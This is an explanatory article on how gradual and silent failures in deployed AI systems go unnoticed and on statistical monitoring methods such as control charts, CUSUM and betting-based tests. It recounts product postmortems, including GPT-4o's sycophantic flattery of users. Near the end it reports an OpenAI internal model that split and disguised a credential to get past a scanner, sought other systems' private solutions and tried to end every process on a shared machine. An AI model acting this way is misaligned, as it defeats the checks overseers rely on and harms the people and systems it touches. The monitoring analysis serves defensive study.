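Engineers set an alarm threshold at the smallest problem they want to know about. Microsoft's monitor with a threshold of 4% failed calls would not alert them if 3.9% of a service's calls failed for a year.

Small increases in error rates at several steps can also add up. Suppose each of the insurer's claims passes through ten automated steps, such as reading the invoice and looking up the policy, and each step goes wrong on 0.2% of claims. If any error spoils the decision and the errors are independent, about 198 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong. If every step's error rate then rises to 0.4%, but each alarm goes off only at 0.5%, about 393 decisions a day are wrong and none of the ten alarms goes off. An alarm on the final decisions could catch this, but only if the insurer knew which decisions were wrong.

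Liu proposes that silent failures in agent systems generally work this way, and models the error that people finally notice as a sum of deviations, each too small to trigger a guard. This model fits the insurer's ten steps well, but it does not fit every silent failure. Deviations can cancel out, agents repair some of them, and a single large fault can stay hidden if it affects few enough people.

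### Noise, averages and moving baselines

Engineers test AI systems on a limited number of items, so scores vary by chance. Suppose an update lowers a model's true accuracy from 90% to 87%. If engineers test the old and new versions on separate sets of 500 items, using the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, they will detect the fall only about a third of the time. The number of items per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is approximately

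n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Here n is roughly 1,800. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a fall half as large takes about four times as many items. Testing both versions on the same items usually takes fewer. If the new version fails on 5% of items that the old one got right, and gets right 2% that the old one failed, about 600 are enough.

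A fault that affects only a small share of the traffic is harder to detect in an average. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, where half the answers are bad instead of the usual 10%, the overall share of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.32%. By the same formula, engineers would need about 140,000 items from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If they compared the faulty server directly with a healthy one, about 20 items from each would be enough.

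But engineers would have to know which group of requests to check. They can divide requests by server, model, customer, language or time of day, and if they tested 200 healthy groups at the 5% standard, they would get about ten false alarms.

An average can also stay level because it measures the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the diversity of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

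A moving baseline can hide a large decline. Suppose quality falls by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and a monitor compares each week with the one before. Each comparison shows a loss of only 0.1, but after 30 weeks the total loss is 3 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical output is then worse than 99.9% of those at the start. Comparing each week with the average of the previous four raises the measured loss only to 0.25. An alarm set at 0.5 would never go off with either moving baseline, but would go off in the fifth week with a baseline fixed at the start.

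Managers make the same mistake when they judge each audit against the last one. A fixed baseline avoids this, but customers and their requests change too. After a year, many of its alarms may reflect a different mix of claims rather than a worse system.

### Three product failures that passed the companies' tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of declines that their own tests missed.

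| | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults introduced | August 5, 25 and 26 | March 4 and 26, April 16 | April 24–25 |
| Main repairs | September 2–16 | April 7, 10 and 20 | April 27–29 |
| Published reach | 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once | None | No share given; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
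| Checks that did not stop it | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, trial releases | Code reviews, software tests, internal use, quality evaluations | Offline evaluations, safety evaluations, trials with users |
| What exposed it | User reports | User reports, then broader evaluations | User feedback and internal signals after release |

#### Overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On August 5, 2025, 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, began going to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. A faulty setting introduced on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a change on August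 26 exposed a compiler bug that could make a model skip the most likely next word.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. It had also been hiding the deeper compiler bug, but they had no way to see that in advance, so removing it looked safe.

Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a damaged model could still pass. Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine traffic change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

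The share of requests a fault affects is a poor measure of how many people it reaches. At 0.8% per request, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. In practice, follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Their conflicting reports looked like random variation.

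#### Overlapping changes to Claude Code

After these bugs, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems serving customers. About six months later, users were again the first to notice a decline, this time in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, so this was a misjudged trade-off rather than an undetected fault. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7 after users objected.

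On March 26, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that many staff were also using different versions of the program from customers.

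On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in most final answers. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop. A test with a few hundred items could easily miss a drop of that size.

The evaluations promised in 2025 may have tested the wrong layer. The earlier faults were in the systems that run the models, while the new ones were in the software around them. Anthropic says customers who used the models directly were unaffected. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude was reasoning less and doing less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified.

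#### An over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

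Suppose each of three changes makes a model one unit more agreeable, and harm begins at two and a half units. Each change would pass if tested alone, but the three together would cause harm. OpenAI tested the combination it planned to release, so it didn't need to test every possible combination, which would be impractical because even ten changes can combine in 1,023 ways. The model still passed because the release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems.

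The user trial had a similar blind spot. OpenAI judged its results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please people could therefore do well in both training and the trial, so this looks like a common-cause failure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

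Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and completed the release on April 25. Two days later it was clear the model was misbehaving, and on April 28 the company began restoring the previous version.

The Anthropic episodes lasted a month or more. The GPT-4o problem was probably easier to catch because the model's behaviour changed suddenly and for many people at once. When a fault spreads slowly or affects only some requests, users have no clear before and after to compare.

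### Overlap without a cascade

These cases show hidden degradation, but none establishes a recursive cascade. The faults at Anthropic came from separate changes, and most would have happened without the others. Their symptoms overlapped, which made each fault harder to diagnose. This is a mild form of missed failures weakening detection, but nothing in either account suggests that the effect kept growing.

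The Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning came closest to creating a feedback loop. Each turn left Claude with less of its earlier reasoning, which could lead to mistakes that later turns built on, but the loop ended with the session. GPT-4o's flattery might have started a longer loop if OpenAI had trained the next version on the approval ratings it earned. OpenAI restored the old model within days and did not say in its account whether it used any such ratings in later training.

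### Complaints without a single cause

Users exposed all three declines, but their reports are noisy. In autumn 2025, many complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse around the launch of a new model in September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the Codex team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. To investigate, the team moved all OpenAI employees to the same set-up as customers and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. It found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

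It did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, partly because it was summarising its own summaries. Tibo reports that a growing share of sessions used this feature and that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools, so some of the decline probably came from changes in how people used it.

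Even a thorough investigation can miss the cause of a slowdown. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a change released on October 1, 2025, slowed Codex down, and the team's search missed it. johnzfitch, a developer, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release.

### How many failures are silent?

Bajaj calls silent failures that none of a system's existing checks reveal "evaluation blindness". The blindness is structural if no check on the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if such a check was possible but missing. The failure to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy looks incidental, since OpenAI could add a test for it afterwards.

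Bajaj collected 50 incidents to see how common such failures are. Only 36 come from public records, such as court documents and company reports. The other 14 are composites built from anonymised patterns of failure in companies. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, and people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

All six incidents in Bajaj's "operational" category are composites, so they don't show how often real operational failures are silent. The evaluation failures category adds five public incidents that are silent by definition, because the measuring system itself had failed. Without those five, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

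Even that estimate is rough, because Bajaj alone labelled the full set, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software. Failures that an alarm stops early seldom reach a court or a newspaper, so public records probably exaggerate the share of failures that are silent. But those records also omit undiscovered failures, which has the opposite effect.

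### Healthy parts of a failing whole

Sometimes nobody can see the decline because each team or company watches only its own part of the system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that auditors mostly examine either individual components or the finished application. Auditors who test components separately miss how they affect one another, while those who test the whole application may find a bad result without knowing which combination of components produced it.

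The paper's example is an invented mental health chatbot for employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, although no component has obviously malfunctioned. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

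Anthropic's reasoning bug, for example, arose from the interaction between the model's extended reasoning, the interface to the model and Claude Code. Anthropic missed it despite controlling all three. When the company later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not the older Opus 4.6. One bug is weak evidence, but the result suggests that seeing more of the system helps only if the reviewer is capable enough to use that information.

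When the parts belong to different companies, nobody may be able to see the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company sees everything its own agents do but not the pattern they form with other companies' agents. It also describes a "joint evaluation gap", in which no company can test the combined system when it lacks access to the other companies' agents.

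In one of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical examples, competing shops use AI agents to set prices, and each agent learns separately that undercutting the others does not pay. Prices settle above the competitive level even though the agents never message each other. The report also cites evidence of a similar effect with simpler software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors. Each station's own figures would have looked excellent while its customers were paying for the higher margins.

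By combining their records, companies can find a fault that each would miss on its own. Suppose 20 insurers use the same document-reading service, and each normally finds about 100 errors a month. This count typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100, by chance. If a fault in the service adds eight errors a month at every insurer, none of them has much reason to investigate. Their combined count would normally be about 2,000, with a typical variation of about 45, so an extra 160 errors would stand out.

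Somebody would have to collect the 20 counts. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), regulations and standards usually make developers, providers and deployers responsible for monitoring, and these organisations work from the data they can access themselves. Public incident databases cover multiple industries but rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures. In interviews for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people in financial services described compliance teams that relied on news links shared informally. Such links can warn an insurer about a conspicuous failure elsewhere, but not about eight extra errors a month, which would never be reported in the news.

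## Statistical methods that add up small deviations

A single insurer can also combine weak evidence by adding up its own readings over time. A long run of slightly high error counts is probably not chance, even though one such count means little. Engineers developed the oldest of these methods for factory production, decades before there were AI systems to monitor.

### Control charts

Suppose auditors examine 1,250 of the insurer's AI decisions each week, before any other check has corrected them. At the usual error rate of 2%, they find 25 wrong decisions on average, and the count varies by chance with a standard deviation (σ) of about 5.

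Walter Shewhart devised the first control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ from the baseline, which here means fewer than 10 errors or more than 40. When nothing is wrong, it raises a false alarm about once in 370 readings. But the chart uses only the latest reading, so it is slow to reveal a small change. If the true average rises by half a standard deviation, to 27.5, the chance of an alarm is only 0.64% a week, and the average delay is 155 weeks.

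In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of deviations. The auditors first express each reading as z, its distance from the baseline in standard deviations. They then update the total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

Subtracting the allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the total never falls below zero, so a good month can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit h. (A second total, with the signs reversed, detects changes in the other direction.) With k at 0.5 and h at 5, ten weeks might look like this:

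| Week | Wrong decisions | z | Old total + z − 0.5 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 28 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 34 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 31 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 29 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 (alarm) |
| 10 | 33 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 9, although no count came near Shewhart's limit of 40. The total was last at zero in week 2, so the best guess is that the increase began in week 3. The counts from week 3 to week 9 averaged 31.3, an error rate of 2.5%. This estimate is probably a little high, because an alarm is more likely when chance has pushed the counts up.

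The exponentially weighted moving average, which *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces to a 1959 paper by Roberts, is an alternative that gives recent readings more weight:

new average = λ × new reading + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ at 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. This average also crosses its limit in week 9 for the insurer's counts, when it reaches 30.3. Setting λ to 1 turns the method into a Shewhart chart, and a small λ makes it behave much like a CUSUM.

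*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of readings before each chart raises an alarm. The first row shows the average wait for a false alarm, and the other rows show the average delay in detecting a real shift.

| Size of shift | Shewhart (3σ) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
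| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a half-σ shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

Bourazas (2026), in the university lectures *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the allowance, k, should be half the size of the shift the designer wants to catch. No other chart with the same average wait for a false alarm then detects that shift sooner. A k of 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of one σ. With k at 0.25 and h at 8, a CUSUM would detect a half-σ shift in about 29 readings. It would raise a false alarm about once in 368 readings, almost the same rate as the Shewhart chart.

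Even 29 weeks is a long time. The half-σ shift here is a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.2%, which is hard to detect in a weekly sample of 1,250. If the auditors examined 5,000 decisions a week, the same rise would be a full σ, and the CUSUM with k at 0.5 would take about 10 weeks to detect it instead of 38. The insurer would get an earlier warning, but the auditors would examine roughly 50,000 decisions before the alarm in either case.

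#### When the readings or the baseline are unreliable

The figures in the table assume that each week's chance variation is independent of the last. Successive readings are often correlated, for example when a difficult batch of claims takes several weeks to clear. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 if the correlation between successive readings is 0.5. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern and chart only the differences from it.

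The baseline is also an estimate. If engineers underestimate σ by 10%, the limits they set at 3σ are really at 2.7σ, and a Shewhart chart raises a false alarm about once in 144 readings instead of once in 370. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends wider limits to allow for estimation error. In its example, with 100 baseline readings, the limits of a weighted average must be about 15% wider to give 90% confidence that false alarms will be as rare as intended. The wider limits delay detection only slightly.

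### Checking after every reading

Many teams monitor an AI system by running an ordinary significance test on its recent scores and repeating it whenever new data arrive. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk grows more slowly when tests reuse most of the same data, but *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that it keeps growing with more tests. It also grows with some popular drift detectors, which limit false alarms within one window of data but not over the whole life of the system.

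*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using scores that a language model gave another system's answers. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated with every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams that had not changed. On streams that did change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change. A team could divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among all its planned tests, but each test would then be much less likely to detect a real change.

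#### A fair bet against the system

Newer methods avoid the problem by treating monitoring as a gamble. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, on each audited decision, that the insurer's error rate is above 2%. A wrong decision doubles the gambler's money, and a right one multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the error rate really is 2%, the bet is fair:

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

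The gambler can't expect to profit from a fair bet, so a large profit is evidence that the error rate has risen. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this exact:

P(money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100, because with a higher chance, stopping at $100 would yield more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often or long the team checks. Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value and its history a test martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present one.

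If the error rate rose to 4%, the money would typically reach $100 after about 600 decisions. The gambler can change the bet size at any time, as long as each bet depends only on past readings.

The guarantee makes alarms slower when a system has worked well for a long time before its error rate rises. After 1,000 decisions at an error rate of 2%, the gambler would typically have about a fifth of a cent left. If the error rate then rose to 4%, an alarm would take about 1,400 decisions, compared with 600 if the gambler still had $1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this extra delay by starting a new gambler with $1 at every decision and adding up all the gamblers' money. Its guarantee is weaker. A false alarm will eventually occur, but on average no sooner than after c decisions.

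Page's CUSUM can work in nearly the same way. In its general form, the total is the logarithm of one gambler's money, which is topped up to $1 whenever it falls below that. A team can therefore safely check the CUSUM after every reading, as long as it wants a long average wait between false alarms rather than a high probability of never having one.

### Tracking the errors of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply this kind of guarantee to a model's error rate. They argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do little harm. The engineer chooses a tolerance, and the alarm goes off when

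lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The lower bound stays valid no matter how often the engineer checks it. In the paper's simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 labelled test cases was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. For a model with a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm would go off once the lower bound passed 17.5%.

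They also trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Only shifting a digit's position consistently harmed the classifier enough to raise an alarm, although a person would arguably find that distortion the mildest. An engineer guessing which distortions mattered might have ignored it.

To detect gradual drift in a model's performance, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average error since monitoring began. This allows for change at any speed, but a good early record can delay the alarm. If the model made 10% errors on its first 10,000 cases and 30% afterwards, its average error would pass 17.5% only after 6,000 more cases. Restarting the test regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

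#### When the mix of cases changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate harmless changes in the mix of cases from harmful ones. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, no alarm is necessary. But if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children, the model's old predictions are wrong and someone should retrain it.

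One method ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on a set of reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on the ranks can't expect to profit. When the mix of cases changes, the method gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones, which makes the bet fair again. If the gambler still wins enough to raise an alarm, either the new cases are too unusual for this correction or the relationship between cases and right answers has changed. The second explanation is more likely if a separate monitor that checks only the inputs finds no change.

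In tests on three datasets in which that relationship changed, this method took between 116 and 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took between 537 and 803. Both were set to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. When both instead used the weaker guarantee of a long average wait before a false alarm, the difference was small on two of the three datasets, so the choice of guarantee can matter as much as the choice of method.

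Prinster and colleagues had to add a condition to their main theorem after finding a counterexample with only three readings. They say this did not affect their experiments. Still, a proven false-alarm rate depends on assumptions that an engineer may not be able to check in a running system.

### Monitoring with few labels

Both methods need to know the right answers, at least eventually. One way to save work is to combine a few human labels with many from an automated judge. Suppose the judge marks 4% of the insurer's 10,000 daily decisions as wrong. People check 500 of these and find 2.4% wrong, while the judge marked 3% of the same 500 as wrong. The judge overstates the error rate by 0.6 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

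4% + (2.4% − 3%) = 3.4%

If the judge and the people disagreed on only seven of the 500, this estimate would be about as precise as one from 740 human labels alone. A judge that disagreed with people more often would help less, and one whose labels were unrelated to theirs would not help at all.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that applies this correction to each batch of data and combines it with a bound that engineers can check at any time. The bound is approximate, so every batch still needs a reasonable number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same idea to test a model's average error over time, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

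#### When the judge changes

An automated judge is usually another company's model, which that company may update without notice. If the scores then fall, engineers can't tell whether their product got worse or the judge got stricter. Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. A separate betting test checks whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones has changed. The product can't affect these examples, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

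In 60 trials in which Li replaced the judge with a different version, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product. In another test, a stricter instruction to the judge lowered the product's scores, and the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 trials. On a second dataset, where the instruction had a larger effect, it did so in all 240 trials.

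The method reports a single cause. If both alarms go off close together, it attributes them to the judge, so a team might miss a decline in the product that happened at the same time. The fixed examples could also become unrepresentative, and a change in how the judge scores a new type of request might not affect its scores on old ones.

Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in just one of them, at any of three budgets. A monitor that kept a separate tally for each topic and scoring criterion did detect it. Using many tallies requires higher alarm limits, but in this case the clearer signal more than made up for the lost sensitivity.

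### Monitoring without labels

Some methods don't require engineers to know which of the model's answers are correct. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes their general form, in which engineers compare the model's recent outputs with those from an earlier period and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. They might compare how often the model chooses each answer or how confident it is.

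Such a comparison can miss a serious decline. The insurer's system might approve 8,000 of its 10,000 daily claims, including 100 that it should have refused, and wrongly refuse another 100. If each type of mistake rose to 500, the system would still approve 8,000 claims a day, but its error rate would have risen from 2% to 10%. If the incoming claims and all other features of the outputs stayed the same, nobody could detect the extra errors without checking some of the decisions.

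Label-free methods therefore have to assume something about how a model fails. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, which uses disagreement between models as a sign that performance has declined. D3M limits false alarms under certain assumptions, but its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Disagreement is also a poor signal when the models make the same mistake. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes a label-free alarm for models that keep adapting to new data after release, which is a harder case.

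Text and images are harder to monitor because they can change in so many ways. A monitor that looks for one specific change may miss others, while one that looks for any change is less sensitive to each. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns what to bet on. After each new item, the program revises its hypothesis about what has changed (for example, that the images have become blurrier), then bets that the next item will fit it. It compares that item with a small reference set from before the change, so that an ordinary item gives the program no advantage.

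In theory, the false-alarm guarantee holds only as the reference set becomes large, but Zhou and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough in practice. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate. When the change was narrow and easy to describe, monitors that used a language model to suggest hypotheses were the fastest. These monitors also described the change for engineers, but did not show whether it did any harm.

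### Combining several monitors

The same arithmetic can combine different monitors on the same day. Suppose ten monitors of the insurer's system each show a reading one σ below normal. None of them is close to an alarm. If ρ is the correlation between the normal fluctuations of any two of the n monitors, the joint score is

sum of the z-scores / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If ten independent monitors each read one σ low, their joint score is −10/√10, or −3.2, which would set off a 3σ alarm. With a correlation of 0.3 between monitors, the score is −10/√37, or −1.6, which is unremarkable, because the ten provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones. Adding more monitors with the same correlation would barely help. Even a thousand, all one σ low, would give a joint score of only about −1.8.

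This matters most when the monitors use similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes. A company that assumed the monitors were independent and set its alarm at −3 would expect about one false alarm in 740 readings but would get one in 17. It can estimate the correlation between monitors from a period when the system was healthy, but a new shared fault could raise it later.

Dependence can also make a problem easier to see. If two monitors have a correlation of 0.9, most of their fluctuations are shared and cancel out when engineers subtract one standardized reading from the other. If the first monitor is one standard deviation below its average and the second is one above, the difference between them is about 4.5 of its own standard deviations from its average. Engineers can use this by running an unchanged copy of the old model on the same claims as the new one. A week of difficult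 claims lowers both scores, so a gap between them is more likely to come from the new model.

A joint score can hide a problem that affects only one monitor. If one reading is 4σ low and nine are at their expected values, the joint score for independent monitors is only −1.3. The company therefore also needs individual alarms, with thresholds adjusted for the number of alarms.

The betting methods offer a safer way to combine monitors when nobody knows the correlation between them. If ten gamblers each start with $1 and none can expect to profit, their average wealth can't be expected to grow either, however closely their results are related. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the average. Averaging is good at catching one strong signal but poor at adding up ten weak ones. If one gambler has $1,000 and the other nine have nothing, the average is $100, which sets off the alarm. If all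 ten have $2, the average is only $2. Multiplying their wealth would give $1,024, but that is valid only if each gambler's bet would still be fair given what the others had already won.

### An AI agent's actions as a sequence

Trajectory-level monitoring means judging an AI agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) explains why the company adopted it for an internal model that could work for days or longer. In one task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions, but a scanner blocked its command because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the command ran, so the scanner never received the complete credential. The model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get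 around the scanner.

A monitor that added up suspicion scores might have missed this too, because neither piece has to look suspicious by itself. The monitor has to assess what the pieces do together. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the sequence as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

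Adding up scores is more useful when every step is weak evidence of the same thing. If an agent takes five independent steps, each three times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, the combination is 3⁵, or 243, times as common in harmful sessions. But if only one session in 10,000 is harmful, about 41 harmless sessions would still show that pattern for every harmful one that does. Steps are also rarely independent. An agent that keeps retrying a broken command may repeat the same suspicious action many times for one innocent reason.

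Long sessions also produce more false alarms because the monitor runs more tests. A monitor that examines 1,000 separate actions, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each, would raise an alarm in 63% of harmless sessions. Judging the session as a whole could reduce that percentage, but only if engineers set the alarm threshold for the whole session and account for how often the monitor checks it.

#### What OpenAI's replay test showed

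OpenAI had paused access to the model after the incidents. Before restoring access, the company recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

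The test is evidence that the safeguards can catch the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like those in the test. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it recreated or give a detection rate. Even if the monitor had caught ten out of ten serious cases, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may have contained no misbehaviour to catch.

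OpenAI also does not give a false-alarm rate. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests there were a fair number. The replays could not measure the false-alarm rate well because they all came from situations where the model had previously misbehaved.

OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI might not know about a circumvention that the monitor missed. The statement also covers only one deployment, not the research evaluations from which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face nine days earlier.

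### What to do with an alarm

A statistical alarm means that something has changed by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the change may be in users' requests, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback from users or the policy on what it should refuse. The type of change can also be unclear, because a CUSUM for an upward shift in the average also reacts to greater variation. In an example from Bourazas, doubling the standard deviation without changing the average cuts the wait for an alarm from 200 readings to about 15.

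Ordinary changes in the business can set off the alarm too. Suppose the insurer's system gets 1% of simple claims and 5% of complex ones wrong, and a quarter of claims are complex. The overall error rate is 2%. If a storm raises the complex share to half, the overall rate becomes 3%, although the system is no worse at either type. The alarm is justified because more customers are getting wrong decisions, but restoring an older version of the model would not help them. The insurer might need more reviewers until the storm claims are settled. Separate charts for simple and complex claims would stay level, showing that the increase came from the mix of claims.

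If the new mix turned out to be permanent, the insurer would have to replace its baseline or put up with a meaningless alarm. But a new baseline could hide any real decline that happened at the same time. Auditors could reduce that risk by checking a fresh sample of decisions before the baseline is replaced. The insurer could also keep the original baseline as a second reference.

#### Can a monitor warn of a collapse in advance?

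Control charts detect a decline that has already begun. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is close to a tipping point while its average still looks normal. Near such a point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its readings should become more variable and each should be more strongly correlated with the one before.

In the recursive model, c is the amount by which each undetected fault weakens the checks. Raising c from 0.001 to 0.0015 brings the tipping point closer and increases the share of a small disturbance that remains after a week from 83% to 90%. If the weekly noise stays the same, the variance of the backlog rises by about 59%.

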